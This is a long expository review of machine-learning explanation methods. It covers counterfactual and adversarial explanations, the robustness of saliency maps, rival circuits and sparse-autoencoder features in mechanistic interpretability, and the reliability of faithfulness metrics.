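In large models this problem can have solutions that are useless as explanations. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total increases it by about 1.5. That could easily flip the decision, although nobody could see the difference. A nearest counterfactual then exists by the formal criterion, but a person comparing the two images learns nothing about why the decision changed.

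A counterfactual explanation can still mislead even if it must include a visible change. A search could add a hat to a photograph, along with the invisible changes that flip the decision, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the hat mattered. Requiring the counterfactual to change only a few features is a better safeguard, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this requirement often conflicts with making the change imperceptible. Attacks that alter a single pixel are an exception.

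Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent, and argue that one is explanatory if people can interpret what has changed. They conclude that good explanations of neural networks will require ways to interpret the hidden layers. Freiesleben replies that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual does not. He adds that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, while an attacker can tolerate a larger change. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

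Freiesleben's distinction is sensible, but the search can't apply it because the formula above doesn't contain the correct label. A program that minimises the formula will return a misclassified input if that is the nearest one.

An adversarial change can still be informative when people understand the features. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant obtains a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. The counterfactual "you would have been approved with two more pets" is poor advice, but it shows that the model relies, absurdly, on the number of pets.

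### Do robust models have better explanations?

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same decision when its input changes slightly. If a model gives the same decision for every input within distance $r$ of $x$, any counterfactual for $x$ must be more than $r$ away. Making $r$ large enough that a change of that size is visible therefore rules out invisible counterfactuals, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are realistic.

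Experiments suggest that robust models have more meaningful explanations. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the saliency maps of ordinary networks barely relate to the image, while those of robust networks often show the structure of the object. It also notes that robust training reduces accuracy. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites evidence that counterfactuals are more meaningful for robust models, and presents a method that generates counterfactuals and feeds them back to the model during training.

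A saliency map that looks like the object is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The plain gradient measures local sensitivity exactly in both ordinary and robustly trained networks. Robust training makes the model less sensitive to patterns that people can't see. Freiesleben describes a theory that such patterns are often real and predictive features of the data. If that is right, a strange saliency map may accurately describe an ordinary network, and robust training gives the developer a model that is easier to explain without improving the explanation of the original.

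Robust decisions don't guarantee robust explanations, either. The lender's rule of taking the higher income is robust, since changing both records by 100 euros never changes the score by more than 100 euros, but its slopes still jump at the corner. Developers may have to train models specifically to give robust explanations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did this for a network that recognises handwritten digits, by training it against changes designed to disrupt the saliency map. The maps became much more robust, with little effect on accuracy. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, though, so accuracy might fall more on harder tasks.

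### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues say their attacks don't show that the explanation methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the network behaves differently at the two. Likewise, A's and B's explanations differ because the lender's rule uses A's payslip and B's tax return.

A developer can investigate the cause by testing the explainer and the model separately. If rerunning the explainer on the same input changes the scores, the explainer's randomness is at least partly responsible. If the scores are repeatable, the developer can slightly change individual features around each input and check whether the output changes as the scores predict. For A, a slightly higher payslip changes the output and a slightly higher tax return doesn't, so the difference between her explanation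 and B's reflects a real difference in the model's behavior. If the model responded the same way around both inputs, different slopes would be an error in the explanations. Methods that use a distant reference, such as SHAP, require a different test.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual measures confuse these two causes. Their alternative compares the explanation of $x$ only with explanations of inputs that are both close to $x$ and have nearly the same output for the predicted class. It averages the distance between explanations over such inputs:

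$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(\tilde{x})\|\right].$$

They trained an image generator for each image to find suitable inputs. They then compared a well-trained and a badly trained version of the same network on each of three image datasets. On one dataset, the two versions were 84 and 57 per cent accurate. Measured by sensitivity, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method for the better network but ranked fourth for the worse one. With the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both.

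A consistent ranking is useful if the aim is to choose a method before knowing how good the network will be. But it doesn't prove that the measure isolates the explainer's faults, because two networks with the same output can be sensitive to different features. Applicants A and B have the same output, so the new measure would penalise the slope even though it correctly shows that the rule uses different records. Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on their test of faithfulness, which suggests that choosing a method for robustness alone could be a mistake.

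When an explanation's instability truthfully reflects the model, it can even serve as a warning about the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) added seven kinds of noise to the text given to five language models, all small by current standards. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on accuracy or explanations. Replacing letters with digits and symbols, as in "@r7ful" for "artful", did more damage to both, yet one model's reported uncertainty hardly rose even as its accuracy fell steeply. They suggest that a change in the saliency map can then reveal a problem that isn't visible in the model's confidence. The evidence is weaker for larger models, since the robustness pattern they found for Integrated Gradients was limited to the smaller ones they tested.

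All of this assumes that nobody designed the model to deceive. LIME and SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs, so a dishonest provider can build one that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the inputs these methods use. Fokkema and colleagues cite work showing that providers can use such methods to hide a model's biases. The explanations could still be perfectly robust, with similar applicants all receiving the same misleading scores.

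## Is there one correct account of the mechanism inside a network?

A provider can make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations because both methods rely only on the model's outputs. Full access to a network's internal activations gives a researcher much more evidence, but it doesn't always single out one mechanism. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers have found thousands of candidate explanations that pass the standard tests.

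### Two strategies and their tests

Researchers who look first for a circuit and researchers who start from a candidate algorithm use different tests, which Méloux and colleagues set out. In the circuit-first strategy, the test of a circuit $S$ is its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from that of the full network $g$:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x) = g(x)\right].$$

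The researcher interprets the circuit by assigning a meaning to each of its neurons and checking that the meanings are consistent with what the neurons compute.

In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher searches for neurons that hold the algorithm's intermediate values and tests them using interchange intervention accuracy. For example, the earlier loan rule, known as XOR, approves a loan if exactly one of income and savings is adequate. One algorithm for it computes $P$ (whether at least one is adequate) and $Q$ (whether both are), then approves if $P$ is true and $Q$ is false.

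Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron holds $P$. She runs the network on an applicant who has neither, but replaces that neuron's activation with its value for an applicant who has only income. Making the same swap in the algorithm makes $P$ true and leaves $Q$ false, so the algorithm now approves. If the network also approves, the swap counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that match.

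This test can distinguish between algorithms that always reach the same decisions. Another algorithm for XOR computes $R$, whether only income is adequate, and $T$, whether only savings are adequate, and approves if either is true. If the researcher takes the swapped value from an applicant whose income and savings are both adequate, the first algorithm approves, because $P$ is true, but the second refuses, because $R$ is false. One neuron therefore can't perfectly match both $P$ and $R$, though different neurons in the same network might still match different algorithms.

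### Counting explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 had zero error. On average, each of these had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested two of the 56 XOR formulas that could fit the network's depth. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a total of 159 mappings onto the network, not counting mappings contained in others.

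The raw totals may exaggerate the problem, since two circuits can differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful. But Méloux and colleagues judge most of the explanations incompatible, and two incompatible ones would be enough to rule out uniqueness. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and different network sizes. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to save computation. The medians also leave out networks for which the search found no valid explanation,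 so a network can have none, at least when explanations must be combinations of logic gates.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The decline was significant only up to four gates. Large language models perform many tasks, which might limit the number of explanations, but they are also much larger, which might increase it. Experiments on tiny networks can't establish which effect is stronger.

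One larger example suggests that size alone doesn't limit a network to one valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its small final part. If the earlier part has even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

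### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for rival circuits in GPT-2, an early language model. A circuit here is a set of connections between the model's components. The main task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

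The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share. Each circuit scored the right name higher than the wrong one in every test sentence when the researchers cut all connections outside it.

However, low overlap doesn't prove that the circuits work independently. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90 per cent of the second circuit remained. The 96 shared connections may include the ones that matter most. Evidence from repeated searches also suggests this. Twenty circuits, averaging over 900 connections each, had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone achieved more than 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7 per cent.

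Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When the researchers searched for circuits that excluded all three, they found none with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the full task. They succeeded only after separating sentences that mention the recipient first from those that mention the recipient second. This separation makes the task easier, because a circuit could then always choose the first name, or always the second, without identifying who gave the drink. For the task as a whole, the evidence for a small shared core is stronger than Chen and colleagues suggest.

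They also prove that rival circuits exist under certain assumptions. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is roughly the sum of contributions from individual connections. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets, and many of these must have nearly the same sum. If the model's preference is strong enough, small differences between the sums don't change the answer. This explains why there could be many accurate circuits, but it also suggests that some are arithmetic coincidences rather than separate strategies the network learned.

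Earlier researchers had found backup components in GPT-2 that take over when someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish their rival circuits from these backups because the rivals are already active when the model runs normally.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found circuits that look different, but concluded that these circuits carry out the same computation. In their main task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C", and has to predict "D". They varied how common the words or word fragments were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

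The circuits found for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different connections, but these differences don't show that the models had specialised. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

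Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference between mechanisms. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that the tests distinguished them. Their main experiment could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or specialisation within a component. The experiment is good evidence that different circuits can perform the same computation, but its copying task is simple. A developer who wants to edit particular connections would still need to know which ones the model relies on.

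Describing a network more coarsely can make the circuits found for a task more consistent, but those circuits may then reveal little about that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models at two levels of detail. Circuits made of whole components were consistent for a given task, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to the task but inconsistent.

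A model may use more than one mechanism for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of one task could overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. If a model handles two kinds of sentence differently, each kind needs its own explanation, and the two explanations don't conflict because they concern different inputs.

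### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Researchers often support a claim about a mechanism by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked a language model a riddle whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and different neurons.

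Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered about half of the questions well enough for those questions to be included. For each of these questions, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" In most cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

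Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Often a few neurons were enough to flip the answer, and sometimes one was. The table shows how often two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

| Model | Questions included | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
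| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Replacing 12 random neurons in the same layers never flipped an answer. But comparing the chosen neurons with random ones can't show that the chosen neurons carry information about the question. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. So Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held information specific to each question.

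The two-step experiment gave a more mixed result. Activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. Activations from the matching first step reduced it by 152 to 189 per cent, where anything over 100 reverses the preference. The effect was therefore partly specific to the intermediate answer and partly general disruption.

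The study is a preprint by a single author, with at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz counted an answer as flipped if the model scored the first word or word fragment of the intermediate answer higher than that of the final answer. Yavuz didn't check the disjoint subsets by letting the model write out its reply. The results apply only to the 12 neurons chosen for each question. Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

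Even if the counts are right, two groups of neurons that can each flip an answer could belong to one mechanism that fails when either group changes. Under the AND rule, for example, changing either income or savings reverses an approval, because approval requires both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a particular group of 12 neurons isn't necessary for the flip, but weak evidence that the model has several ways of reaching the right answer.

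### Features that depend on the random seed

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ by adding up a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx z_1\mathbf{e}_1 + z_2\mathbf{e}_2 + \dots + z_F\mathbf{e}_F,$$

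where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a feature and most of the weights $z_i$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses.

The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on the random seed used to train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. The model and data were the same in every run, so this variation comes entirely from the explanation method, unlike the differences between equally good models in a Rashomon set.

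Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more closely with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never, with the larger group reappearing almost every time. The models and dictionary sizes were different, so the higher average doesn't contradict the earlier 30 per cent.

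The unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns, such as a particular string of letters.

The unstable features weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of them differ in the way that two people's directions differ when one describes positions on a map using north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west. If so, the region is reproducible even though the choice of individual features within it is arbitrary.

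They also pooled features from several autoencoders and built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The resulting dictionary is more repeatable, but a feature could recur because of how autoencoders work rather than because the model uses it.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

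*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the lack of a unique explanation to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the data equally well, as with the unstable autoencoder features. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, as with backup components.

The main remedy for underspecification is to admit fewer kinds of explanation. The algorithm-first strategy needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and this map can be restricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can instead be any reversible function, however complicated, then under a few assumptions every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it.

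The most important assumption is that each layer's activations retain enough information to recover the whole input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input and assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. The theorem also assumes that every output is reachable from each layer, that there are only countably many inputs, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

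Most researchers avoid this result by restricting the map to linear functions. In one experiment, linear maps matched an algorithm well in the early layers of a small network but much worse in its third layer. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the algorithm depended on the restriction. Flexible maps could even match an algorithm to language models with random weights.

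The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that a search will find one from limited data. For another algorithm, the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tried never did much better than 50 per cent. Still, a researcher who allows any map can find mechanisms that aren't there. Allowing only linear maps makes the test meaningful, but it relies on an assumption about the network that needs its own evidence. There is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, so a researcher who makes this assumption may miss a real mechanism.

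The main remedy for overdetermination is to test the network in more ways, especially by changing its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example, adapted here to a loan. Neurons A and B each switch on if income is adequate, and the network approves the loan if at least one of them is on. The last three columns show what each circuit predicts when any neuron outside it is fixed at "off".

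| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Inadequate income | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Inadequate income, A forced on | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Inadequate income, B forced on | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

All three circuits pass the first two tests. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between the two one-neuron circuits, because A and B play identical roles. Forcing each neuron on in turn rules out both of these and leaves only the circuit that contains both pathways.

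Results from GPT-2 also suggest that stricter requirements narrow the choice of circuit. When Chen and colleagues required circuits only to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections. When they required circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34 per cent.

But the remedy has limits. In the loan example, we knew which neurons to force on, but in a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and a researcher may not know how to trigger it. Many incompatible explanations of the XOR networks remained even when perfect interchange intervention accuracy was required. When the available tests can't separate the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

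### Does uniqueness matter?

Pragmatists answer that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe autoencoder features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

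*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one natural set of parts. It suggests explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. This is a good reason not to expect one level of description to serve every purpose, but it doesn't resolve the XOR case, because the rival explanations there have the same aim and level of detail.

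Realists think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that research should find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), links good explanations to compression, which means summarising many observations by exploiting regularities. Such virtues can help researchers choose between candidate explanations, but not between A and B in the loan example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence fits several.

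A dispute about small networks gives some support to the view that there is one correct account. Researchers trained the networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. One proposed explanation was that the networks multiply matrices that represent the elements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found no evidence of this and proposed that the networks use cosets, which are sets of related elements.

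*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then found that both accounts had described individual neurons correctly but had not precisely described how they work together. It tested its own account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every case. The two earlier accounts had conflicted partly because they were incomplete, and the more complete account made progress, though it didn't fit all 100 networks tested.

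Pragmatists and realists also disagree about what an intervention proves. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over a method that searches for an algorithm's variables inside a network. Critics objected that changing the activations can switch on a dormant pathway, so the explanation may misrepresent how the network normally works. One reply was that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That is a reasonable defence if the goal is to steer the model, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who wants to know how the model works without intervention.

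Even a pragmatist has reason to reject some rival explanations. Suppose a developer wants to stop the loan network from using income. The circuit containing only A predicts every ordinary decision correctly, but switching A off changes nothing because B still works. To control the network, she needs the explanation that includes both. If she plans to remove a whole region, the choice between two sets of autoencoder features that cover it matters less, because either set would lead her to the same change.

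## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures that a developer could use to find the most faithful of several explanations for one decision. Most involve changing the features that an explanation picks out, running the model again, and checking whether its output responds as the explanation implies. But two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the measures or a sign that they test different things.

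### Removing the named features, or keeping only them

Write $s(x)$ for the model's score for the decision it made, such as the probability it gives to the predicted class. Suppose an explanation names a set of features $R$. Let $x^{\setminus R}$ be the input with those features removed, and $x^R$ the input with only those features kept. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, introduced two measures:

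$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R).$$

High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is good, which is confusing, because a low number means that the named features are sufficient.

The two loan rules show how much these measures can differ. In this example, an applicant has adequate income and savings, and the explanation is "income". Approval scores 1, refusal scores 0, and removing a feature means changing it to "inadequate".

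| Rule | Income removed | Only income kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Approve | Approve | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| AND | Refuse | Refuse | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

Comprehensiveness tests whether the approval depended on income, which is true under AND but not OR, while sufficiency tests whether income was enough, which is true under OR but not AND. The first claim corresponds to the contrastive sets described earlier and the second to the sufficient reasons, but each measure checks only one altered input instead of all of them.

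An explanation can get the worst score even when no other explanation of the same length would do better. Under the OR rule, "savings" also has a comprehensiveness of 0, so no one-feature explanation can improve on that score. An explanation that names both features gets a perfect score on both measures under both rules. Longer explanations have an advantage, so a fair comparison has to use explanations of the same length. For text, researchers often average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

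### Curves, errors and correlations

A feature attribution also puts the features in order, and deletion and insertion curves test that order. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes the highest-scoring feature, then the next, and records $s$ at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. A closely related measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages the falls. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features,

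$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\right].$$

An insertion curve starts from a blurred image, or some other input with little information, and restores the features in the same order. A large area under the curve is good because the top features soon bring back the original score.

If the ranking for the loan applicant is income first and savings second, the deletion scores are 1, 1, 0 under OR and 1, 0, 0 under AND. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.75 and 0.25. The insertion areas, starting from an applicant with neither, are also 0.75 and 0.25. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. That score is 0 for both rules, even though their separate areas differ.

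Two other measures use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Infidelity treats the list of scores $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the output will change when someone subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right].$$

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets $S$ of a fixed size and asks only whether sets with higher total scores cause larger falls:

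$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \text{Corr}_S\left(\sum_{j \in S}\phi_j,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\right).$$

Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can ruin the infidelity.

Infidelity depends heavily on which perturbations the researcher chooses. If "adequate" is coded as 1 and "inadequate" as 0, and each perturbation removes one feature at random, the perfect attribution under OR is (0, 0), as though neither feature mattered, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Under AND it is (1, 1). The Shapley values, 1/2 each under both rules, have an infidelity of 0.25, and the attribution (1, 0) has 0.5. But if the perturbation always removes both features, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. Faithfulness correlation can't score attributions for either rule, because removing either feature has the same effect and a correlation requires variation.

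### Inputs the model has never seen

All these measures require someone to decide what removing a feature means. In the loan example, it meant recording the applicant's income as inadequate, which gives the model unfavourable information about her instead of withholding information. With photographs, researchers paint pixels black, blur them, or replace them with an average or random colour. A network was probably not trained on photographs with thousands of scattered black pixels, so its score may fall because the image is strange, even if those pixels didn't matter. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes this as an underlying problem with insertion and deletion tests. Tabular data has the same problem, because removing one of two correlated features can create a combination of values that no real applicant has,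 as with marginal Shapley values.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its image scores over black, average-coloured and blurred references. This makes the result depend less on any one reference, but all three kinds of altered image may still be unlike the images the network was trained on.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more radical solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes an attribution for every image, removes a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels from each, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. A large fall counts in the method's favour. The new network has seen damaged images during training, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. To allow for randomness in training, the researcher trains five networks for each combination of attribution method and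 share of pixels.

This can expose attributions that look reasonable but miss much of what matters. The 2021 study applied ROAR to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When it used Integrated Gradients or either of two other methods to select which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

However, *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR tests a series of retrained models, so it measures which features in the dataset are useful more than which features the original model used. In the earlier example, the lender had two nearly identical records of income, and its model A used only payslips. "Payslips" is a perfectly faithful explanation of that model. But if the lender removes the payslips and retrains, the new model can use tax returns with exactly the same expected error, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. The paper that introduced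 ROAR acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Blurring a saliency map without using the model or the data can't add information about the model. Yet Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that such processing often raised ROAR scores. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps, which appeared on three image datasets and also in ROAD, a variant of ROAR. There was already a hint of this bias in the 2021 study, where smoothing the maps from one of its own methods brought that method level with two others that produce smoother maps.

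### Early tests of the measures

A measure of faithfulness should give consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such measures do, using statistics that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its decisions on 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the network.

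The rankings depended on details that researchers rarely justify. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, Gradient×Input ranked first if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did if they used random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, which should leave the output nearly unchanged, the order of the methods reversed and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest the edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

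Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. However, one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others, so low values do not necessarily mean that the measures are faulty. The edge detector's success is stronger evidence against them. The study covered a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues say that their results illustrate what can go wrong, not how often it does.

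Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared measures on text. In one example, the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation was the best of four according to how few words had to go before the decision flipped, and the worst according to sufficiency. To find out which measures deserve more trust, Chan and colleagues defined "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure $F$ puts the more faithful of two explanations first:

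$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$. Nobody knew which real explanations were the most faithful, so they paired each explanation from a standard method with a list of random scores and assumed that the random list was worse.

For BERT, comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation above random scores in 77 per cent of pairs, and sufficiency did so in 74 per cent. Checking whether removing the top word flips the decision succeeded in only 8 per cent, mainly because the decision rarely flips, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also quick, needing at most five runs of the model per explanation. But random scores should be easy to distinguish from a real explanation, and even the best measure ranked them above it or level with it in nearly a quarter of cases. Some of these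 errors may come from the explanations rather than the measures, since the test assumes that LIME and the other methods beat random guessing.

Diagnosticity also varies with the details of the test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used normalised versions of the two measures on partly different tasks, and reported diagnosticity of only 39 per cent for comprehensiveness and 35 per cent for sufficiency. Versions that took account of each word's score reached 53 and 46 per cent. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences, and edits the models to give better evidence of which explanation is faithful.

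Other studies ran larger tests or used models for which the correct explanation is known. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) applied 20 measures to 17 saliency methods, producing 378,000 scores. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested measures on decision trees, whose workings are visible. They ran two experiments with 52,000 images each and concluded that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

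### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test measures of faithfulness by damaging an explanation and checking whether each measure scores the intact version above the damaged one. This doesn't require knowing the best explanation. They represent each explanation as a set of curves, one per feature, showing how the feature's contribution varies with its value. They then add increasing amounts of random noise to the curves, or shuffle each curve so that its contributions are matched to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often the measures passed this test on 13 real datasets, where chance is 50 per cent.

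| Measure | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Rebuilding the model's output | 93% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
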